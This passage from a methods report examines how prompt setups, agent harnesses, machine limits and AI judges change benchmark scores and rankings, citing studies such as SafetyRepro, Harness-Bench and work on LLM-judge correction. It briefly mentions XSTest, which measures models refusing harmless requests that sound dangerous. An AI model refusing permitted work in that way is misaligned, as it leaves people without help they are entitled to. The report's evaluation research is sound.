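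Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, divide the method into four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for all the rest. They place it in the same family as extreme bounds analysis, which Leamer proposed in 1983 for regressions where the right set of variables is uncertain. In one example, they reanalysed a study which found that news outlets report more on China in countries that trade more with it. The estimated effect was positive in all 144 analyses, but in some it was not statistically significant because the 95% interval included zero.

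### The grid in SafetyRepro

In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues compared the three evaluation packages and also applied the idea to comparisons of AI models. They tested three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and were compressed to fit on a consumer graphics card. They used TruthfulQA, BBQ and three other benchmarks: CrowS-Pairs, which, like BBQ, tests for social bias; ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises implicit hate speech; and XSTest, which tests whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

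The setups varied in four ways:

- The prompt was a bare question, a question with a role for the model to play, a detailed instruction, or a request to reason step by step.
- The model always chose the most likely next piece of text, or sampled at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7.
- The prompt contained no worked examples, three or five.
- A program extracted the answer from the model's text, or compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options.

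Scoring by comparing probabilities involves no sampling, so it has only 4 × 3 = 12 setups, while scoring free text has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. Four benchmarks used both methods and had 48 setups each. CrowS-Pairs can be scored only by comparing probabilities, so it had 12. With three models, the grid has 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 cells, each holding one model's score on one benchmark under one setup.

A setup qualified only if every value in it had a documented source in a benchmark paper, a package's defaults or related research. Li and colleagues put the better-established values in a core tier, and the step-by-step prompt and the temperature of 0.7 in a "stress" tier. They excluded prompts with more than five examples, which are rare in published tests of this kind, and all model judges, which would have added differences between judges. They fixed the rules in a version-controlled file in advance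 but did not register it with an outside body. The tiers also involve some discretion, since the core tier includes a temperature of 0.3, which Li and colleagues chose themselves and which no package they cite uses as a default.

### Flip rates and orderings

For any two models, the flip rate is the share of setups that go against the more common result:

flip rate = min(setups where A leads, setups where B leads) / number of setups

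If A leads in 36 of 48 setups and B in 12, the flip rate is 12/48, or 0.25. A rate of zero means the lead never reverses, though there may be ties. The highest possible rate is 0.5, when each model leads in half the setups. The table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible orderings of the models occurred.

| Benchmark | Flip rate, all setups | Orderings, all setups | Flip rate, free text only | Flip rate, probabilities only | Flip rate, core tier | Orderings, core tier |
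|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 5 | 0.361 | 0 | 0.407 | 4 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.407 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 5 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 0.444 | 4 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 6 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 3 | – | 0.250 | 0 | 2 |

On every benchmark, at least one pair of models switched order depending on the setup. On XSTest, a tester could get any of the six possible orderings of the three models by choosing the right setup, although one ordering appeared only at a temperature of 0.7.

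These two scoring methods, like the three packages' scoring rules, measure different things, so Li and colleagues recalculated the flip rates for each method separately. On TruthfulQA, all 12 setups that compared probabilities gave the same ordering, so part of the 0.479 comes from switching between methods. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the free-text setups alone gave slightly higher flip rates than both methods combined, and they still produced all six orderings on XSTest, so switching methods can't explain those reversals. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because only the free-text setups include sampling.

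Another possible cause was the program that extracted answers. In the worst ToxiGen setup, it found an answer in only 48% of one model's responses. Li and colleagues recalculated using only setups where the program found an answer in at least 95% of each model's responses, and all six orderings of the models still appeared on XSTest.

### Conclusions from model-written labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied social scientists who use language models to label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. A researcher might have a model mark each sentence of British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether the Conservatives' sentences are more often right-wing than Labour's. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses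 and compared each conclusion with the one human labels supported.

They then calculated how often a researcher who picked a configuration at random would reach the wrong conclusion. They averaged the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect with the rate for those where the labels did show one. The average was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. Some of these errors are mild, because a result that moves from just below the usual significance threshold to just above it counts as a changed conclusion.

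Baumann and colleagues also found that, for 68.3% of the significant effects, at least one configuration led to the wrong conclusion that there was a significant effect in the opposite direction. That figure depends heavily on which configurations were searched, since each task had at least 90, including some with very weak models. A randomly chosen prompt with GPT-4o, the best model in the study, reversed only 4.3% of the effects.

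These results show what would happen if researchers accepted only effects that were significant under every configuration. At least one configuration missed the effect in 98.1% of the cases where a real effect existed, so the rule would accept at most 1.9% of real effects. It would also accept at most 0.8% of false ones. With only the seven best models on the list, it would accept up to 32% of real effects. Baumann and colleagues recommend a less strict form of multiverse analysis, in which researchers choose the configurations in advance and report the spread of results across all of them.

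### When one setup disagrees

A single setup can therefore overturn a conclusion that every other setup supports, and sometimes that setup is broken. An early version of Li and colleagues' code cut off the ends of long prompts, including the question. After they fixed this and seven other bugs, individual scores moved by up to 51 points. Before testers give up a conclusion because of one setup, they should check that setup for such faults, but they should check the other setups just as carefully.

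Chance can also produce a reversal, and this becomes more likely as the list of setups grows. Suppose the first coding model is 3 points better than the second under all 48 setups. With five runs of each of the 200 faults, the measured gap has a standard error of 1.1 points. Any one setup would put the wrong model ahead only 0.3% of the time, but at least one of the 48 would do so 14% of the time. If the real gap were 2 points, at least one would do so 81% of the time. Testing two models this way would take 96,000 runs, which is expensive for agents.

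Repeating each setup helps to separate its effect from chance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and ran each set at least twice. When the default instructions were rerun, the verdict changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the verdict on 26.9%, so most of that apparent effect was random variation between runs. Yorke recommends choosing a short list of setups in advance and reporting how much the results change when each is repeated.

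The same experiment shows why the size of a reversal matters. On a scale where 50 means the two models are equal, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 53.0 and 53.9 under the four sets that let the judge reason first, and between 49.4 and 49.9 under the four that asked only for a verdict. The flip rate was therefore 0.5, the highest possible, even though GPT-4.1 mini never scored more than 0.6 points below 50. Li and colleagues' measure also counts any lead, however small. Testers could instead set a margin in advance and count only reversals that exceed it.

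### Who decides what is acceptable

Testers can also influence the result by choosing which setups to list, as Linde and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could make a lead look secure by listing a dozen nearly identical prompts, and a rival could overturn it by adding one peculiar setup. Writing the list in advance stops testers from tailoring it to the results, but the list may still be badly chosen.

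In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that analyzed the same data with different lists of acceptable choices and reached different conclusions. The first team ran a multiverse analysis on three data sets and concluded that any link between teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology is small. The second objected to some of the first team's choices, ran its own multiverse analysis, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

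Some disagreements of this kind arise because the analyses answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe a critic who reanalysed a multiverse with widely varying results. Once the critic had settled on a single target quantity, many of the analyses no longer made sense, and these analyses had caused much of the variation. Testers should therefore choose the target quantity before they list the acceptable setups. If the claim is about the answers users will read, comparing option probabilities doesn't belong on the list. For *SafetyRepro*, the relevant column is then the free-text one, and TruthfulQA's flip rate is 0.361 instead of 0.479.

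### Averaging the same grid

Averaging over prompts, as the third approach recommends, would give a definite ranking on every benchmark. These are the three models' average scores across the 48 setups, in percent:

| Benchmark | Mistral | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 51.9 | 54.0 | 59.2 |
| BBQ | 66.1 | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| ToxiGen | 79.8 | 81.1 | 75.7 |
| XSTest | 85.1 | 80.3 | 76.1 |

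On XSTest, Mistral leads by 4.8 points on average, even though all six orderings occur somewhere in the grid. A list of those orderings wouldn't show that Mistral leads on average, or by how much.

But the average depends on how many setups of each kind the testers listed. Free text counts three times as much as probabilities here, only because it could be combined with three sampling settings. If Li and colleagues had left out the two higher temperatures, each scoring method would have counted for half. Listing near-duplicates of a setup changes the flip rate, because it is a proportion of the list, but doesn't change whether a conclusion holds under every setup.

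For the same reason, a flip rate of 0.25 doesn't mean that B has a 25% chance of being the better model. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result in a multiverse to be the most likely one. Supporters of the approach can reasonably reply that testers have no honest way to assign probabilities to the setups. But a company that has to pick one of two models must choose even when the setups disagree, so an average with openly stated weights is more useful to it. Requiring every setup to agree is better suited to a safety claim such as "no acceptable setup takes the model above this danger threshold", because an attacker can choose the setup.

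### Larger and newer models

The flip rates in *SafetyRepro* come from three small models that were already old when the study appeared, so they probably overstate how easily stronger models swap places. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of two of the models, Qwen (32 billion parameters) and Yi (34 billion), under four of the core setups. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the gap between a model's best and worst scores shrank to 2 to 7 points, from 10 to 35 for the smaller versions. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, the gap grew slightly, and Qwen's scores on TruthfulQA still varied by 63 points, so greater size didn't remove the problem. These runs measured only how much scores varied, so they don't show how often two large models would swap places.

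Part of the instability comes from rigid scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) ranked four open models of similar size under 12 prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average correlation between the rankings from two prompts was 0.30 when the scoring compared option probabilities and 0.92 when a model judge read the written answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Since *SafetyRepro* excluded model judges, its rankings may be less stable than those from a test with more flexible scoring.

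A newer study, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), found steadier rankings than *SafetyRepro*, though it varied only the grading. It used 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score six models on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The prompt's wording shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. But the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means that two rankings disagree on as many pairs of models as they agree on. This means that two judge prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs. In *SafetyRepro*, tau was between 0.05 and 0.16 on the four benchmarks with 48 setups.

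None of these experiments tested agents.

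## Harness, tools and machines: part of what is measured, or a source of error

Changing the harness, tools or machine can change an agent's score, but testers disagree about whether that change is an error. If the claim is about a model, differences between harnesses are a source of error, so testers should use one harness or average over several. The harness is part of what is measured when the claim is about a deployed agent, because a company that buys a coding product gets the model and harness together. A repair that succeeded only because the harness retried a failed command therefore counts as a success for that agent.

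In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that a company should count the gains from a better harness, but they object to reading the same score as a ranking of models. To rank models, they allow either one harness for every model or several harnesses crossed with several models. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) instead recommends treating the model and harness as a single solver.

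These recommendations are compatible because they concern different target quantities. A claim about the model alone is harder to define. A model can't open a file without a harness, so its "own ability" can only be its score in a stated harness or its average over a stated set of them. Developers also train models for particular harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while untuned models varied far less. An average over many harnesses would understate how well a model trained for one harness performs for people who use it as its developer intended.

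### A ranking that reverses

As in Messing's Total Evaluation Error model, each score is a sum of effects:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance

The interaction is positive when a model does better in a harness than its own average and the harness's average would predict. Two of the models and two of the harnesses that Zhang and colleagues tested give a small example. The scores are percentages of coding tasks solved:

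| | Minimal harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 65.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 59.25 |
| Average | 53.75 | 64.5 | 59.125 |

GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 points in the minimal harness and trails by 2 in the full one. Leaving chance aside, the model moves the score by 0.125 points either way, the harness by 5.375 and the interaction by 1.125. Squaring these effects shows that the harness accounts for 96% of the variance, the interaction for 4% and the model for less than 0.1%.

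With two models and two harnesses, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here. The harness effect accounts for nearly all the variance in this example, but it shifts both models' scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The reliability of model rankings therefore depends on how large the interaction is relative to the model effect, not on whether the harness explains more variance than the model.

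### Similar models in dissimilar harnesses

The four scores come from a larger experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tested what they call the binding constraint thesis. It holds that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice among leading models of similar ability. They reason that a model receives only the information the harness gives it, and can correct a mistake only if the harness reports it.

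They ran GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness kept the whole record of earlier steps and passed on raw error messages. The improved one summarised old steps, offered only relevant tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the model's work at every step, watched for loops and could return to an earlier state.

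Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, was 7.8 times the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses. Every pair of models switched order in the ranking at least once.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) proved in *MedicalHarness* that both of those averages include the interaction between harness and model, so comparing them shows only whether the harness effect is larger than the model effect. When the interaction is separated out of the nine scores, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance and the model for about 3%. The rest comes from the interaction and chance.

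The design makes a result like this likely. Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of one another, and built the three harnesses to differ. Similar models will show little variance, however much the choice of model matters elsewhere. The selection is legitimate because the thesis covers only models of similar ability, but the ratio of 7.8 doesn't apply to models in general. Zhang and colleagues say that the ratio isn't universal, and that the variance across harnesses depends on how testers sample them.

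The reversals also might not recur on another 100 tasks. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to have caused them, since the two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point. But if the variances were like those of the invented coding models, the standard error of a gap on 100 sampled tasks with two runs each would be about 3.5 points, which is larger than either gap in the two-by-two table.

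Even so, an interaction of this size matters when a claim covers harnesses in general. In Zhang and colleagues' scores, the interaction between model and harness has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the same holds for the two invented coding models, and the testers used only one harness, the standard error of the models' 3-point gap rises from 2.1 points to 3.5 for such a claim. Running each fault once in each of five harnesses, instead of five times in one, would lower it to 2.4 points without any extra runs.

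### Changing the list of models

A larger experiment shows how much the answer depends on which models testers include. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models in seven widely used harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks, plus 26 that involved images or other media. Splitting the average scores on the general tasks gives these shares of the variance, in percent:

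| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| All except Qwen3.8-27B | 71 | 11 | 17 |
| Only the eight larger models reached through an API | 31 | 28 | 41 |

The tasks, harnesses and scoring are the same in every row. Removing one weak model that did badly in two of the harnesses raises the share attributed to the model from 51% to 71%. Removing the other weak model as well lowers it to 31%, because the remaining eight have similar averages. Comparing a few similar models in a few dissimilar harnesses therefore can't show whether the model or the harness matters more in general. The shares apply only to the models and harnesses tested, and can change greatly when testers choose different ones.

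The last column includes both the interaction and chance variation, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. If their runs vary as much as the invented coding agent's, chance would account for more than half of the figure in the bottom row.

Some of the interaction between model and harness is real, since the run logs show how it arises. Qwen scored 65.1 in the harness OpenCode and 25.9 in another, Goose. In the Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were to a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the command line instead. A tester who knew only the Goose score would badly underrate Qwen.

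Yao and colleagues also measured what a user gains by matching the harness to the model. They chose harnesses using some tasks and tested the choices on others. Picking a separate harness for each model, instead of one for all, changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Most of the apparent fit between models and harnesses was therefore too small or too unstable to improve average scores.

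Wang and colleagues' medical study is smaller, but they ran each combination of model and harness three times, which lets them separate the interaction from chance. Five open-weight models attempted 107 tasks, such as calculating risk scores and searching patient records, in each of five harnesses. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. With only three runs per combination, chance alone would produce about half of that interaction.

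On questions about long patient histories, whether the model or the harness affected scores more also depended on which models were included. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness did across all five models, but less across the three that the study features most prominently.

Wang and colleagues also found that the harness often affects whether an agent answers at all more than how well it answers. On the two kinds of task where they could compare these effects, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points, while average scores on questions answered in every harness usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both how often runs finish normally with a gradable result and how often they succeed. In its tests of four harnesses on six benchmarks,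 the best harness for a given model sometimes depended on which measure was used.

### Evidence from leaderboards

Leaderboards cover more systems than these experiments, but the developers decide which combinations to submit. The reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found most neighbouring ranks too close to separate also compared harnesses for five models:

| Model | Harnesses | Gap between best and worst (points) |
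|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 |

It concluded that the choice of harness can matter more than the choice between top agents. But it compared the gap between the best and worst harnesses with the gap between agents ranked next to each other, whose scores are bound to be close. A fairer test would compare the gap between the best and worst harnesses for one model with the gap between the best and worst models in one harness.

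*How good is your harness?* uses a statistical model to separate the effect of the harness from that of the AI model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), using scores from many benchmarks, instead finds that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. That analysis had no term for the interaction between model and harness, so it couldn't detect a harness that helps only some models.

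*Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark with a result between these, where changing the harness shifted scores by up to 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by up to 29.4. All these figures are gaps between the best and worst options, so one very weak model or harness can make them large.

Leaderboard entries can also be hard to check because developers don't always publish the whole harness. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the top Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6 from the developer's published code, and names unpublished components as the suspected cause.

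### Models of autumn 2026

Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76. One possible reason is that a capable model can recover from a confusing error message by itself. But the share of tasks completed in full varied about as much for strong models as for weak ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average, that share ranged from 23% to 32% depending on the harness.

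Newer models also show harness effects. *ShellBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on everyday tasks. These two tied for the top score of 65.3%, with GPT-6 Astra running in a harness called Pi and Claude Fable 5.2 in one called Hermes. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, 8.2 points below its average across five harnesses.

Some harnesses shifted a model's score further from its average across harnesses than others did. The standard deviation of these shifts was 1.4 points in OpenClaw and 4.7 in Claude Code. Scores in OpenClaw mostly follow each model's average, which is a reason to prefer it as the standard harness for comparing models, though this depends on which harnesses went into the average.

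### Time limits and context limits

The size of a harness effect can depend on the budget. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that they released after auditing the original. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher.

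They then allowed up to 32 times as long for each task. The gap for GPT-5.4 closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Terminus-2 had mostly been slower, and the time limit had stopped runs that could have succeeded. Across the agents in the audit, more than half of failed runs had timed out.

The 20 points belong in the measurement if the claim is about how well GPT-5.4 serves a user who needs an answer within the standard time limit, but they are an error if the claim is about which tasks it can solve at all.

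Context limits work in a similar way. *Same Model, Different Harness* compared two versions of one harness on 169 coding tasks. One kept the full conversation, and the other shortened old tool results as the context filled up. When the model could read only about 20,000 tokens at a time, shortening raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a much larger context, the two versions had close results on two of the three benchmarks.

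These results suggest running a harness comparison at two or more budgets. If the gap disappears at the largest budget, the harness mainly affects speed or memory use. If it remains, the harness probably affects which tasks the model can solve at all.

### Tools and the open web

Tools can help one model much more than another. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, reran two coding benchmarks after blocking most network access and hiding the repositories' later history. Both the network and the history can contain the published fix for the bug the agent is meant to repair. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point, but Claude Opus 4.8 Max's changed by 9.1 points. The unrestricted setup had favoured the model that made more use of those sources.

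Blocking web search makes a coding test less realistic, because working programmers can search the web. But with web access, a model can copy an existing answer, which it couldn't do for a new bug. The score with web access restricted is therefore a better guide to how well a model repairs new bugs. Cursor prefers tests built from unpublished code, where agents can keep their usual tools without finding the answer.

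Web pages and software packages change after a benchmark's release. Buchanan and colleagues found that such changes had affected 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A model tested in June and another tested in November may therefore face different tasks under the same name.

### Memory limits

The machine can change the score even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness under six policies, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

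Raising resources to as much as about three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the agent was solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with the basic tools. A tight limit favours the second approach, so the memory limit can interact with the model just as a harness does.

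The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks use less memory. In a test of 227 problems with ten runs each, providing five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their machines. That is a sensible rule of thumb for Terminal-Bench, but other tests may need a different threshold.

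As a remedy, Anthropic recommends setting two limits for each task: a guaranteed amount of memory, and a higher ceiling at which the system stops the run. The ceiling should be chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. Terminal-Bench used this method to set resources for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Terminal-Bench also uses its version numbers to show what each change requires: a new first digit means rerunning the models, a new second digit means regrading old runs, and a new third digit means the old scores remain valid.

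### Noise to remove and noise to measure

Extra memory prevents the crashes, but testers can't remove every source of variation. Even with random sampling turned off, a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Changing the order slightly changes the rounding error, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. For an agent, one changed word can lead to a different command and a different result.

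Providers can also update a model without changing its name, and a busy service can slow an agent until it hits a time limit. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day but hasn't measured the effect formally. Epoch AI adds that some harnesses adjust how much reasoning a model does, in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct.

| Source | How to remove it | What to measure or report otherwise |
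|---|---|---|
| Brief memory spikes | Allow room above the guaranteed amount | The ceiling, as a condition of the test |
| Changing packages and web pages | Store fixed copies | Results on several dates, if the claim is about the live web |
| Silent model updates | Request a dated version of the model | Scores on a fixed set of tasks, repeated over time |
| Varying output for the same prompt | Run an open model with software built for repeatable output | Variation between repeated runs |
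| Slow or busy services | Use dedicated machines and generous time limits | Variation between days and times of day |
| Hidden reasoning settings | Use a harness that exposes them | The harness and its version, as part of the system tested |

It is better to remove a source of variation when no user would care about it, such as model failures that occur because the tester's machine briefly ran out of memory. But a company that relies on a busy online service will experience its slow hours, so an evaluation of that service should include them.

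Repeated runs measure this variation only if testers spread them out over time. Suppose daily changes in the service shift the invented coding agent's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If all five runs of each fault happen on one day, the standard error for these 200 faults is 1.7 points, but the formula for fixed questions gives only 0.8. Spreading the five runs over five days lowers the standard error to 1.0. When testers compare two models, running both on the same days also cancels any daily effects that are equal for both.

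Testers also have to decide what to do with runs that break. Buchanan and colleagues left infrastructure failures, such as provider interruptions and crashed machines, which made up about 27% of the runs, out of their analysis of why agents fail. Leaving these runs out can bias a score if long, difficult tasks break more often, while counting them as failures penalizes the model for infrastructure faults. The safest course is to rerun them and report how many there were.

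### An experiment that could settle it

No single experiment can show whether models or harnesses matter more in general, because the answer depends on which of each the testers include. An experiment could answer the question for a stated population, such as the models and harnesses that professional programmers used in a given month. Testers would draw perhaps ten of each at random from usage records, giving popular ones a higher chance, instead of choosing them for being alike or different.

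The testers would run every model in every harness on 200 tasks from many sources, with at least three runs of each combination on different days. Repeating the runs would separate the interaction between model and harness from chance, which Harness-Bench couldn't do. They would fix the versions of everything they could and repeat part of the experiment with a much longer time limit, to find out how much of the harness effect comes from speed. They should publish this plan before seeing any scores.

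The main design needs 60,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues spent about $0.12 per run and Yao and colleagues about $0.25, so the design would cost roughly $7,000 to $15,000 at those prices, and more with the most expensive models or longer tasks. Ten harnesses would still give only a rough estimate of the variance between harnesses, so the report should give an interval for each share of variance.

For a claim about models, the important result would be how often two models swap ranks between harnesses by more than chance would explain. If swaps are rare, one well-chosen standard harness is enough to rank models. If they are common, many pairs of models can be ranked only with respect to a particular harness, and a leaderboard should rank combinations of model and harness instead. For a claim about deployed agents, the testers should choose the best harness for each model on half the tasks, then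 check on the other half whether these choices beat the best single harness for all the models.

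## The grader: a yardstick or a source of error

Graders can disagree, as when one judge passes a repair that another fails, or they can share a mistake, as when every judge passes code that doesn't work. Averaging over more graders reduces the variance that disagreement adds to a score, but not the bias that a shared mistake adds. The error bars in Messing's model cover only the variance.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

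Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model with a true score of 70% has an expected pass rate of 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 69.5%. A model with a true score of 90% has an expected pass rate of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 86.5%. The judge's two kinds of mistake almost cancel for the weaker model but not for the stronger one, so the 20-point gap between them shrinks to 17. The mistakes cancel exactly at a true score of 66.7%. This judge makes scores too high below that point and too low above it.

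Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend undoing the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true score = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of wrong answers it passes. In the example, (0.695 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) gives back 0.70.

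To estimate t and f, testers need people to mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. Testers get t from the answers people call right and f from those people call wrong, so the sample must contain enough of both. Lee and colleagues assume that the human markers agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure, and the human verdict then replaces the judge's as the yardstick.

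The error bar has to include the uncertainty in t and f. If people found R right answers and W wrong ones, and s is the corrected score, then approximately:

standard error = √(variance of the pass rate + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f)/W + s² × t(1 − t)/R) / (t − f)

Suppose the coding agent's judge has the error rates above, and the testers estimated them from 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The agent's score changes from 70% to 70.6%, and the standard error for new faults rises from 2.8 to 3.9 points. Even with unlimited faults, the small number of human labels would leave a standard error of 2.1 points.

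The correction also multiplies every other error by 1/(t − f), which is only 1.2 here but would be 5 for a judge that passed 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

### Error rates that differ between models

Estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves money on human labels, but it works only if the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rate for all of them. Suppose the two invented coding models have true scores of 70% and 67%, but the weaker one's explanations of its repairs are so persuasive that the judge passes 20% of its wrong answers instead of 10%. Its pass rate is then 70.25%, ahead of the better model's 69.5%. Correcting both scores with the 10% rate still puts the weaker model ahead, at 70.9% to 70.0%.

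Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an AI judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a t − f of 0.09 for Gemma compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

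Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to show which model is better. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average of the human marks on a model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust that average, giving the judge less weight the less reliable it is. It correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not contain the true gap.

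Fiedler advises testers to report t − f for each model, with an interval for the difference, and to weaken their claims when the values are low or far apart. This check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a significant 8.9-point lead for Qwen.

### Disagreement about particular answers

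AILuminate is a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to prompts about hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Messing collected responses from four models to 36 of its prompts, which left 141 responses after three were dropped. Three AI judges each marked every response as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

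The verdicts were "safe" 94% of the time. The judges mostly agreed about the overall rate but not about which responses were unsafe. This interaction between response and judge made up 43.9% of the variance, while the wording and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. Messing projects that using one judge instead of three would raise the variance of the overall safe rate by 106%, and that doubling the number of responses would lower it by 38.7%. More responses help because a judge that is unusually strict about one response may be lenient about the next.

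The panel included a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a weak judge might have caused the disagreement. Messing checked this with three leading models as judges. The interaction's share was 60.6%, compared with 23.8% for the original panel in the same check. So a weak judge doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, and borderline responses may be hard to classify. But the experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. It also can't separate disagreement about single responses from a judge's preference for one of the four models, because each response came from one model and both effects fall under the same interaction.

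The 44% becomes 87% when Messing analyses the same verdicts on a different scale. The lower figure measures differences in probability, where two judges can differ by at most 100 percentage points. The higher one uses log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the scale in NIST's mixed model. Log-odds have no upper limit and stretch differences near 0 and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. When one judge passes a response almost every time and another almost never does, their disagreement is therefore enormous in log-odds. The variance due to chance stays at π²/3, or about 3.3, by convention. The shares of variance, in percent, were:

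| Source | Probability scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Response × judge | 44.2 | 87.0 |
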